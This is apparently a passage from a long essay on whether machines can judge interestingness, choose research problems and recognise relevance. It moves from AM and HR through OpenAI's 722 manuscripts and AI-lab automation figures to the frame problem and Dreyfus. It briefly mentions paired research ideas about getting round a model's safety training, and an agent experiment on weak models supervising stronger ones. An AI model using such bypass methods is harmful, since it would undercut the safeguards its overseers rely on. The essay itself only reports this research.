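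This is a good explanation, but it weakens the case for AM as a judge. If a large share of small changes gives something worthwhile, AM's success depends less on its rules for interestingness. Georgiev and colleagues suggested something similar about AlphaEvolve, that elegant objects tend to have short programs. The explanation would also account for why AM found fewer worthwhile results as it went on, since definitions several steps away from sets were longer, and a random cut in a long definition usually ruins it.

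### Measuring interestingness

Colton and colleagues found six kinds of measure in the five programs. Four favoured conjectures that fitted the known examples, and results that were new, surprising or easy to understand. The fifth was how many things a concept applied to. The sixth was relevance to a task the user had set, which returns to the question of serving a goal.

Applicability is the easiest to work out. It is the share of the program's examples that fit a concept. With the numbers from 1 to 20 as the examples, it comes out like this:

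| Concept | Which numbers fit | Applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to itself | All 20 | 1.00 |
| Even | 10 of them | 0.50 |
| Prime | 8 of them | 0.40 |
| Both even and prime | 2 | 0.05 |
| Perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) | 6 | 0.05 |
| Equal to 11 | 11 | 0.05 |

The measure sensibly separates being prime from being equal to itself, which is true of every number. But it ranks being perfect, a property mathematicians have studied since Euclid, level with being equal to 11. It also doesn't determine how to treat a low score. Colton and colleagues note that one program might rate the even primes as dull because it can find only one, while another might rate them as interesting because it can conjecture that there is only one.

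The other measures have similar gaps. The mathematician John Conway said that a good conjecture should be outrageous. A program called HR estimated this by counting how few steps it had shared in building the conjecture's two concepts. Another, Graffiti, discarded statements such as "this quantity is no bigger than itself plus one". These tests remove many worthless statements, but Hardy's fact about 8712 would pass most of them because it is true, unexpected and easy to understand. It is dull because nothing follows from it, and a program can't yet examine the consequences of a statement it has just produced. Colton and colleagues remark that Fermat's last theorem might have ended up in the appendix of a textbook if it had been easy to prove.

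Two of the five programs did add to mathematics. HR found that if a number's divisors add up to a prime, the number of divisors is also prime. For example, the five divisors of 16 (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) add up to 31, and both 5 and 31 are prime. Graffiti's conjectures led to more than 60 papers. Its author, Siemion Fajtlowicz, had restricted it to bounds that graph theorists already wanted, on quantities that are slow to calculate, and he removed the easy conjectures himself.

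### Learning the measure

Samuel's draughts program found its own weights for features that Samuel defined. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tried something similar for mathematics, using a language model to write measures of interestingness. Their system starts with a few definitions and builds more by fixed rules, such as negating a definition or combining two. Each measure is a short program that determines which concepts the system builds on. The system builds theory with each measure for a minute at a time, and scores the measure by how many items it reaches from a list of 180 concepts and theorems in an introductory number theory textbook. The language model then writes variations on the measures that scored best.

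In runs that started from basic arithmetic, random choices reached 4.44 of the 180 items on average. The best of HR's old measures, which divides 1 by the number of steps it took to build a concept, reached 8.55. The best learned measures averaged 23.98, although the four runs differed widely. A version that didn't save and reuse parts of earlier measures did nearly as well, at 22.41.

This is a large improvement over handwritten rules, but even with the best measures the system missed most of the list. The measures also favored the concept "equals", which was useful at first but then filled the theory with empty statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the system found primality late, if it found it at all, and by then the theory was too big for the system to do much with the concept.

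The textbook also has the role that Lenat had for AM. A measure scores well if it leads to things people have already decided to teach, and a new and beautiful concept outside the 180 would score nothing. The researchers have turned the question of what is worth having into the question of what serves a goal. This lets them measure progress, but only progress towards the textbook.

### Asking people and models the same question

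Researchers can ask a language model how interesting something is, instead of building a measure, and compare its answer with people's. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 people with some college mathematics rate school competition problems from 0 to 100. The study used 18 problems, including some that the researchers had altered and one, "What is 28 + 13?", meant to be dull. Twelve models rated the same problems.

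The researchers compared average ratings by squared correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. The models' ratings scored between 0.48 and 0.78 against people's. When the people were split into two halves, their ratings scored 0.72 against each other, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves. There were so few problems that a couple of obviously dull ones could account for some of this agreement.

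The agreement was weaker in other respects. People's ratings of a problem varied a good deal, and most models' ratings didn't vary in the same way. Interest and difficulty were moderately related in people's ratings, with an average squared correlation of 0.47, but closely related in those of reasoning models, at 0.9 or more. These models seem to have rated problems as interesting largely because they were hard. The team also asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad what makes a problem interesting to them. Their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important", while most models, asked fifty times, gave only one or two different answers to each question.

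The Mistral models, including a small one with 7 billion parameters, came closest to people's judgments of how interesting a problem is, but most of them were poor at predicting how difficult people would find a problem. A model can therefore match people's judgments of interest without being especially capable, at least when the people are not experts.

The models' ratings agreed less with people's when models wrote the problems. People gave these problems respectable ratings, averaging about 60 out of 100, but the model that best matched those ratings had a plain correlation of only 0.336, which could easily be chance. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the models wrote a different kind of problem than people do, and that agreement on one kind may not carry over to the other.

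Gangloff's preprint *What makes a theorem interesting?* (November 2026) looks at which theorems mathematicians have already singled out, instead of using questionnaires. The theorems come from Mathlib, a large library verified by the proof checker Lean. Its contributors list the main results at the top of each file, and some theorems also have names or appear on lists of famous ones. Gangloff measured features of each theorem, such as the length of its proof and the length of the chain of earlier results it depends on. He also had a language model rate how significant mathematicians would find it. The table shows how often each method ranked a singled-out theorem higher than one from the same field that had not been singled out. Guessing would score 50%.

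| Method | Main results | On a list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof compared with statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Later use by other theorems | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| All features known at the time of proof | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model, shown the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Features and language model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

No single feature did as well as all of them together, as the problems with applicability would suggest. Surprisingly, later use added nothing to the features known at the time. Much of what Lenat left to hindsight seems to be visible as soon as someone has proved the theorem. For definitions, however, later use was the better guide, and the language model did little better than guessing.

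The method could tell an important theorem from an ordinary lemma, but it was much worse at telling a theorem from a dull variant of it. For each of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants. A dull variant of Euclid's theorem might say that there are infinitely many primes greater than 50. Some of the method's features drew on the surrounding text of the file, which can reveal the real theorem because it leads up to it. Without those features, the method ranked the real theorem first in 33% of cases, against 21% by chance, and even that small advantage disappeared with kinds of variant it hadn't been trained on.

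### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. Two months earlier, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented only a selection of ten. The new collection was far too large for anyone to read through, so somebody had to say which parts mattered.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, so the model had not chosen what to work on. *New Math from OpenAI*, in the newsletter thezvi (2026), quotes a line from the prompt telling the model that even if a problem is open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". Each solution took an average of about three hours of computing.

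The Polish technology site Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) says that OpenAI employees chose the results they thought especially significant and grouped them into families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. There are 372 families, or about nine for every hundred problems, but this ratio can't be used as a success rate, because the problems left out include both those the model failed to solve and those whose solutions the staff thought too minor to publish.

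The result that attracted the most attention concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the primes are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis, which is still open, implies that no zero has a real part greater than 1/2. OpenAI claims a proof that none has a real part greater than 7/8. Previously, the region known to be free of zeros narrowed as the imaginary part increased. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says the result would be "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics, for a human.

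Kontorovich could say this within hours because mathematicians had cared about the question since 1859, so they already knew an answer would be valuable. The claim that the collection settles 90 of the 500 most important open problems, which thezvi repeats from another source, also depends on somebody having ranked those problems beforehand.

Where there was no such ranking, opinions varied with what people wanted. One set of summaries in the newsletter puts the Riemann result first for mathematical importance, a faster way to multiply matrices first for possible practical use (though it isn't practical yet), and a result about pi first for fun. It calls two different results the most shocking.

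Mathematicians who looked at the papers themselves were often less pleased. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems in the collection and tried to read the solution. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* says that only about 300 of the results had computer-checkable proofs, and that some repeated existing work. It also reports a broader complaint that mathematicians can't build on a solution if they don't know how anyone could have reached it.

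Some objected to the release as a whole. Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* quotes the Association for Human Mathematics as calling it a demonstration of power, not of scholarship. Terence Tao shared the Association's statement, which asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI.

These reactions contradict each other less than they appear to, because Kontorovich valued a statement and the editor an explanation. A proof nobody can follow may settle a famous question without revealing the kinship between facts that Poincaré valued. Several proofs have needed correction, and by late October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, so mathematicians will take a long time to find out what is in the rest.

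If the claims hold up, the manuscripts are remarkable evidence of the model's capability, but they provide hardly any evidence about its judgement, since people supplied the problems and picked out the results. OpenAI could test its judgement by asking it to rank all its solutions before anyone else had seen them, then comparing the ranking with the solutions mathematicians are using ten years later.

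### Judgement, or a copy of it

Even if a model's ratings agreed closely with mathematicians' ratings, one view is that the model would only be copying. It was trained on thousands of books that give some theorems a name and a chapter and leave others as exercises, so it can report which ones people admire without any sense of why. Gangloff found something like this. His language model did best relative to the features on lists of famous theorems, which he attributes to its knowledge of what people teach and survey. The poor agreement on problems that models had written also fits this view, because there were no human opinions of those problems to copy.

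The other view is that people get their taste in much the same way, as Turing's remark about teaching suggests. Nobody calls a research student's opinions copies once they extend to theorems the student's adviser has never seen. Models can pass a version of that test. Gangloff tested whether his language model could identify which results authors had thought worth stating in their introductions. He used 1,418 papers that appeared after the model's training, so it can't have been repeating a verdict on them from its training data. It did slightly better on these than on older papers.

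So the model isn't just copying verdicts, but it may still be copying a standard and applying it to new cases. Gangloff himself says that agreement among people of one culture shows only what they have learned to value together.

The two views would differ in cases where the standard later changed. Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published geometries in which Euclid's axiom about parallel lines fails. Few mathematicians took notice for decades. Half a century later, Poincaré found he needed this geometry for his Fuchsian functions. A model that matched the opinions of 1835 perfectly would have rated non-Euclidean geometry as a curiosity, and a study of the kind described here would have given the model the highest score.

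Gangloff comes closest to testing this by trying to predict which results later authors will cite. Given two results from the same paper, only one of which was later cited, the language model picked the cited one 59% of the time. Predictions based on the original authors' choices, such as which results to put in the introduction, were right slightly more often, at about 62%.

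## Choosing which problems to work on

Someone had to do the work of finding the problems behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and logician, thought that finding problems was the larger part of any such job. In *Logical Machines*, an 1887 article in the American Journal of Psychology, he asked how much of the business of thinking a machine could do and how much it must leave to a living mind.

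He began with Swift's engine at Lagado, which he took as mocking the idea that any instrument could do the mind's work. But two men had since built machines that derived conclusions from premises.

### What the logical machines did

William Stanley Jevons, an English economist and logician, built his machine in 1869. *Logical machines* (Amini, 2008) describes it as looking like a very small upright piano. The user typed premises on its keyboard, using up to four letters to stand for properties.

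One of Peirce's examples has the premises "All D is C" and "All C is B". Suppose that D means dachshund, C means dog, B means animal and A means brown. A capital letter means that a thing has the property, and a small letter means that it hasn't. Four letters make sixteen combinations. If all dachshunds are dogs, the four combinations with D and c are impossible, and if all dogs are animals, so are the four with C and b. The machine showed the other eight:

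ABCD, ABCd, ABcd, Abcd, aBCD, aBCd, aBcd, abcd

D occurs in two of these, and both contain B, so all dachshunds are animals. The machine didn't print that conclusion, so the user had to find it in the list. Peirce thought this was much harder than drawing the conclusion without a machine. The list also shows that anything that isn't an animal isn't a dachshund, and that a dachshund may or may not be brown, and nothing in it marked which conclusion the user wanted.

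Allan Marquand, a former student of Peirce's, built a better machine. It needed two key presses for a simple argument that took ten movements on Jevons's, and it arranged the combinations so that the user could see the result at a glance. It still kept letters the user had not asked about. Peirce also noticed that both machines would turn "A or B, and also C" into "A and C, or B and C" "whether it is wanted or not".

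He proposed dealing with the unwanted letters by adding display faces that omitted some of them. A face that omitted A and C would reduce the list above to BD, Bd and bd, making it easy to see that D never occurs without B. So a machine can also do much of the selecting, once somebody has decided that A and C don't matter.

The British philosopher F. H. Bradley insisted that a logical machine's result is not really a conclusion, because the mind that reads it partly makes it. Amini objects that this begs the question, since Bradley seems to count an operation as an inference only if it happens in a mind. Given Peirce's extra faces, Bradley is left with the smaller, more defensible claim that somebody has to choose which letters to ignore.

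### Peirce's two impotencies

Peirce wrote that every machine has "two inherent impotencies". He said that a machine lacks initiative, because it "cannot find its own problems" or choose between different possible procedures. He also said that its capacity has an absolute limit, because it is designed to do a certain thing and can do nothing else.

The limit Peirce saw on machines' capacity has not lasted. He argued that Jevons's machine would have become intolerably complicated with more than four letters, whereas a mind with a pencil and plenty of paper can always go on. Amini replies that the paper is only external memory, which a computer can also have, and adds that Peirce seems to have missed the importance of Babbage's general-purpose Analytical Engine.

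Initiative is harder to address because Peirce used the word for two abilities. One was choosing between procedures, which he illustrated with a theorem about ten straight lines in a plane. The mathematician von Staudt had proved it from a few simple premises, but the proof took 70 or 80 steps, and Peirce asked how a machine could find its way through them. Programs can now search for proofs, but Peirce had allowed for this. He wrote that even a machine that succeeded would do only the kind of thing "it had been calculated to do", since it would look for a proof of that theorem because a person wanted one.

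He didn't think this was a fault, since "we do not want it to do its own business, but ours". He said that a balloon has too much initiative to be convenient, that house-builders don't want an original journeyman, and that the trustees of an American college would not hire an original professor. But if people don't surrender initiative to the machine, they must supply all of it themselves, "and this is the principal labor".

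Nicolson was frightened by much the same limitation. Peirce was content with it, provided people remembered how much work it left them.

Whether initiative is the *principal* labour depends on what the machine has taken over. Suppose a piece of research takes one day of choosing what to do and nine days of doing it. If a machine takes over the nine days, choosing goes from a tenth of the person's work to all of it, without becoming any harder. Even if the machine finishes instantly, the project still takes a day, so it can go at most ten times faster. Peter Young was already partly in this position in 1950, since he took longer to prepare the bomber calculation than the Harvard machine took to run it.

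### Unable, not allowed, or without a reason

Peirce's remarks on initiative conflate three things that a machine might lack: the ability to find its own problems, permission to work on them, and a reason to choose one over another. A journeyman may have the ability but lack permission, because his employer wants a house like the one in the drawings. A machine with no business of its own has no reason to prefer one problem to another. The balloon is a poor example of any of these, because it goes where nobody sent it without choosing to.

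Suppose a research group asks a language model for ideas every Monday. The model reads the latest results and proposes twenty projects, and a manager approves three. Because the manager makes all the choices, this arrangement doesn't show whether the model could make them, so we can't conclude from it that the model lacks initiative.

To test how well the assistant chooses, the group could have it rank the week's twenty proposals before the manager sees them, and then run both its top three and hers. Suppose four of the twenty would succeed. Three picked at random would average 0.6 successes a week. If the assistant's choices average 1.5 and the manager's 1.4 over a long enough period, it can choose about as well as she can, although it has never been in charge. The group has to run projects she would have turned down, because otherwise nobody will find out which refusals were mistakes.

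The manager can let the assistant start its top three projects without asking. Doing so would not make its choices any better or worse, so a rule requiring approval is not evidence that the assistant chooses badly. She may have good reasons to keep the rule even if it chooses well, because some projects are expensive or dangerous and someone has to answer for them.

If the group stopped asking the assistant what to work on, it would propose nothing, which suggests that it has no reason of its own to choose. A timer could prompt it instead, but then whoever set the timer would be doing the asking. Still, a machine doesn't need aims of its own to choose well for somebody else. An estate agent can pick out a good house for a family without wanting to live in it. Whether a machine should have its own aims is a separate question.

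### Who chooses at the AI companies

AI companies now use language models as agents that carry out tasks in many steps, writing and running programs as they go. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had by September reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

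This would be true whether the assistant couldn't choose or wasn't allowed to. OpenAI's figures help a little in telling the two apart. In August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work, but high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

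The amount someone writes is a weak measure of how much they planned, because turning down a bad project takes one word and programming a good one takes thousands of lines. The interventions are better evidence that agents still needed direction, although in some cases people may only have changed their minds.

OpenAI sorted the agents' work using a list from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks, and rates how far AI has automated each one:

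| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Looks things up or polishes text now and then | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4, "leads" | Does most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
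| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this scale for an index it published on 17 September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was at level 3 or 4, which puts about two-thirds at level 3, and none was at level 5. Anthropic's own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

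The verb "leads" has caused some confusion. A person who leads a project has usually had some say in choosing it, but on Epoch AI's scale an AI can lead a task that somebody else chose, as long as it does most of the work. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary's report for Bloomberg, changed the verb to "drives". *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) more cautiously put it in quotation marks.

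The scale also mixes ability with permission. The assistant in the research group could not get above level 4, however good its choices were, because a manager approves them. If she let it act without her approval, it would move to level 5 even if its choices were no better. Anthropic's 26% is therefore much better evidence of how much work people hand over than of how well Claude would choose the work.

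Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) claims that Claude is worse at choosing problems than at solving them. It describes how Anthropic's employees progress from fixing an export button, to finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. According to the essay, Claude now needs people to supply the goal but not the method, and its judgement about which goals to choose still has large gaps. But the boundary between goal and method isn't sharp. An agent investigating a slow network has to decide what to test first, and agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents. In both cases the agent is already choosing problems, though small ones that serve a goal somebody gave it.

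In one experiment, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores were expected to fall between that of the weak supervisor on its own and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

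People had chosen the question and written the scoring rule, as they do for AlphaEvolve. Agents have done worse when no score determined whether they had succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, but their authors were well placed to judge the answers.

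### Predicting which ideas will work

Research taste is the ability to tell in advance which research questions and approaches will prove worthwhile. Judgment about approaches is fairly easy to test by describing two methods, hiding their results and asking which did better.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict which of two competing research ideas would work better. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it look up earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs. It picked the better idea 77% of the time. Strong models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. On a set of pairs about language processing, the trained system scored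 64.4% and human experts 48.9%.

The experts performed at about chance. This reflects less badly on their judgment than it seems to, because the ideas came from published papers, so somebody had already thought them worth an experiment. Much of a researcher's taste may go into rejecting ideas that never get that far. The trained system was also less accurate, at 63.6%, on unpublished ideas.

Experts also have trouble judging unpublished ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang asked 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work. Reviewers had preferred the model's ideas before anyone tried them. Afterwards, the model's ideas dropped significantly more in score than the experts' ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. The result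 is evidence against both the model's ability to produce good ideas and the reviewers' ability to judge ideas before they are tried.

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of choice, the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in which the researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

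Anthropic warns that this isn't a fair comparison between people and models, because it deliberately picked moments when the person's choice could have been better. Even a model with worse judgment than the person overall would often find improvements in such a sample. The comparison between models is fairer, since they all faced the same moments, but with only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

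None of these tests covers the choice of questions. A simple way to value a project is to multiply its chance of success by what success would be worth. A project with a 90% chance of producing something worth 1 comes to 0.9, and one with a 10% chance of producing something worth 20 comes to 2. Someone who could predict success perfectly, and went by that alone, would always choose the safe project. The studies by Wen and Si concern how well ideas work once somebody has decided what they should achieve. A model that predicts how well an idea will work still needs an estimate of what the result would be worth, and making that estimate raises the same difficulties as judging which theorems are interesting.

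### The last human share, or a skill like others

One view is that research taste will be the last part of research that people do. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. They considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas and expected coding to be automated first, which has been right so far. Two years later, Anthropic wrote that people still had an advantage "for now" in research taste, including knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. It acknowledged that more computing power and data might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

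Supporters of this view sometimes add that choosing problems matters most, so a machine that can't do it is only a capable assistant. Anthropic answers that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It expects research to keep accelerating even if Claude never acquires good taste, because each person can direct much more work. If choosing directions takes 5% of the effort, research can go at most twenty times as fast, by the same arithmetic as before. To reach that limit, people would have to choose well twenty times as often. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, which is close to Peirce's point about the principal labour.

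The opposite view is that taste is a skill that AI systems will fail at for a while and then learn. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny. Wen's experiment is stronger support than this comparison, since feedback on 6,000 pairs produced a fairly good forecaster from a kind of model that otherwise did no better than guessing. People probably learn much of their taste from feedback as well. A researcher whose projects take three years each will see the outcomes of perhaps a dozen in a career, so much of what they know about promising problems must come from other people's successes and failures, which a model can also read about.

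Feedback on the larger choices is slow and incomplete. An experiment can show within hours which of two methods scores higher, but mathematicians took decades to see what non-Euclidean geometry was good for. Journals seldom print failures, and the projects that managers turn down usually have no outcome. So the optimistic view seems likely to be right about choosing the next step or the better method, but nobody has yet shown that it is right about choosing questions.

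AI companies are unusually well placed to find out, because their agents' logs record failures as well as successes. They could also run some of the projects their managers reject. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a few hundred would be enough to start.

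## Telling what is relevant in an ordinary situation

A manager who picks three projects out of twenty has a list to choose from, unlike someone who smells burning while laying the table. The forks, the rain outside, the time, the pie in the oven and thousands of other things are all facts about his evening, and he goes to the oven without considering most of them.

Programs that pick useful moves or proof steps work where somebody has settled beforehand what can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this as a standard complaint about the early successes of AI. A chess program has a huge number of sequences to search, but only the position and a few facts about earlier moves, unlike the colour of the opponent's tie, can make a move better or worse. In contrast, almost any fact could decide between the two or three things the man laying the table might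 do.

### Three robots and a bomb

Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates the difficulty with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb will soon go off. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon.

1. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. It has a record that the bomb is on the wagon, but it hasn't worked out that the bomb will come too.
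2. The designers build R1D1 to deduce the side effects of its actions. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. It is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels when the bomb explodes.
3. The designers build R2D1 to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones and ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, putting thousands of irrelevant consequences on a list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

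R2D1 is slower than R1D1 because it has to deduce each consequence before labelling it. Suppose there are 10,000 consequences, and that deducing one takes a tenth of a second and labelling it another tenth. R1D1 will finish in about 17 minutes and R2D1 in about 33. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, on why this happens in any system based on logic. Adding axioms only allows a system to prove more things, so axioms about relevance leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add "annoying statements about their irrelevancy".

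Dennett wanted a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and uses a well-chosen remainder, without going through everything it knows to choose it. People do this when they make a midnight snack. They rely, without noticing, on knowing that beer poured into the glass is no longer in the bottle and that the turkey will move with the plate. They would be surprised to find the glass glued to the shelf, so they must have expected it to move.

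### The frame problem, narrow and wide

Dennett called this difficulty the frame problem. He took the name from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who had used it in 1969 for something narrower. They wanted programs to reason in logic about the results of actions, and found that they had to state what each action does not change as well as what it does. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it. They couldn't prove that he would get through until they added the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

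The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simpler case. Under one rule, painting an object gives it the new colour, and under another, moving an object gives it the new position. Somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden, but the rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. A program also needs statements that moving doesn't affect colour and painting doesn't affect position, which are called frame axioms. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, a programmer would need nearly 100,000 of them, because each action leaves almost all the properties unchanged.

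A default rule would be much shorter: an action doesn't change a property unless there is evidence that it does. The rule implies, for example, that moving an object doesn't change its color, but that conclusion has to be withdrawn if somebody moves the object into a pot of paint. Ordinary logic can't express such a rule, because a new premise there never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, which allow conclusions to be withdrawn when premises are added.

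These logics had problems too. In an example from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. By default the gun stays loaded during the wait, and by default the man stays alive. The two defaults conflict, because a loaded gun would kill him. Nothing in the logic favoured the first default over the second, so it allowed the possibility that the gun had become unloaded during the wait. Researchers have since found ways round this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the narrow problem as "more-or-less solved". McCarthy (1985) already thought it essentially solved in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, his notes on an earlier version of Dennett's essay, and wanted a different name for the wider problem.

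The wide problem is how anyone or anything can act on what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" do this, so it applies to people as well as machines.

A default rule doesn't solve the wide problem. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and assumes that everything else stays put, it will be wrong about the spoon in the cup. What matters also depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that part of the shelf is now bare. Fast retrieval doesn't solve the problem either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that they should look up bananas and mandolins.

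The person who sets a task also cannot list everything that might interfere with it or offer a way around it. McCarthy, whom Dennett quotes, imagined giving a man the old puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat. The man proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter. When given the solution, he objects that the boat might leak.

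### Dreyfus's argument

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had used relevance as an argument against AI in a 1965 paper. He expanded the argument in a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972). He didn't use the term "frame problem", though Dennett thought that many of his complaints were about it.

His example was a bet on a horse race. The horse's form is relevant, but the horse might also be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have had a fight with the owner. A machine that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. The full argument goes roughly as follows:

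1. In ordinary situations, facts that nobody listed beforehand may turn out to matter.
2. People "zero in" on the facts that matter without checking the others.
3. They can do this because they have bodies and needs and are already in a situation, so that things appear to them as connected and meaningful from the start.
4. A digital computer has none of this. It receives separate facts and needs rules to determine which are relevant.
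5. Any such rule holds only in some contexts, so the computer needs a further rule to recognise the context, and another to recognise when that one applies.
6. So a digital computer can't tell what is relevant unless somebody has restricted the situation for it.

The fifth premise describes what Dreyfus called a "regress of contexts". There might be a rule that a smell of burning matters. But the smell doesn't matter if the neighbours are having a barbecue, unless the barbecue is right against the fence, and so on.

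Dreyfus meant his conclusion to apply only to digital computers. He saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, if they used parts sufficiently like those of a human being. Anthony Oettinger, who had written the early learning program at Cambridge, contributed a preface to the book. He found it curious that Dreyfus traced the trouble with digital computers more to their lack of bodies than to their lack of minds.

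### Papert's reply and the game of chess

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, answered Dreyfus's early papers in a furious memorandum, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He wrote that his Aunt Agatha and a taxi driver held the same opinions as Dreyfus and expressed them just as well.

As Dreyfus said, a machine that leaves out some factors in judging a race will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert's best point is that any actual person at the racecourse will too, since hardly anyone there has heard about the goldenrod. He called Dreyfus's comparison the "superhuman human" fallacy, because it compares machines with people who never miss anything.

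This removes the demand that a machine never miss a relevant fact, but it doesn't address the second premise. People misjudge relevance and are still right often enough to get through a day. As the Stanford Encyclopedia says of a similar reply, something has to determine where a limited search stops, and pointing out that people also stop early doesn't explain how they choose where to stop.

Papert also complained, in a criticism that has held up well, that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item only by going down a list, and he drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small ones of the 1950s. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory left out every number between "twenty" and "enormous".

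Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and had twice told the story of a program that lost to a ten-year-old. While the second of his papers was in press, Papert took his revenge by arranging for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, which beat him soundly. A newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence attached. Dreyfus replied indignantly that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

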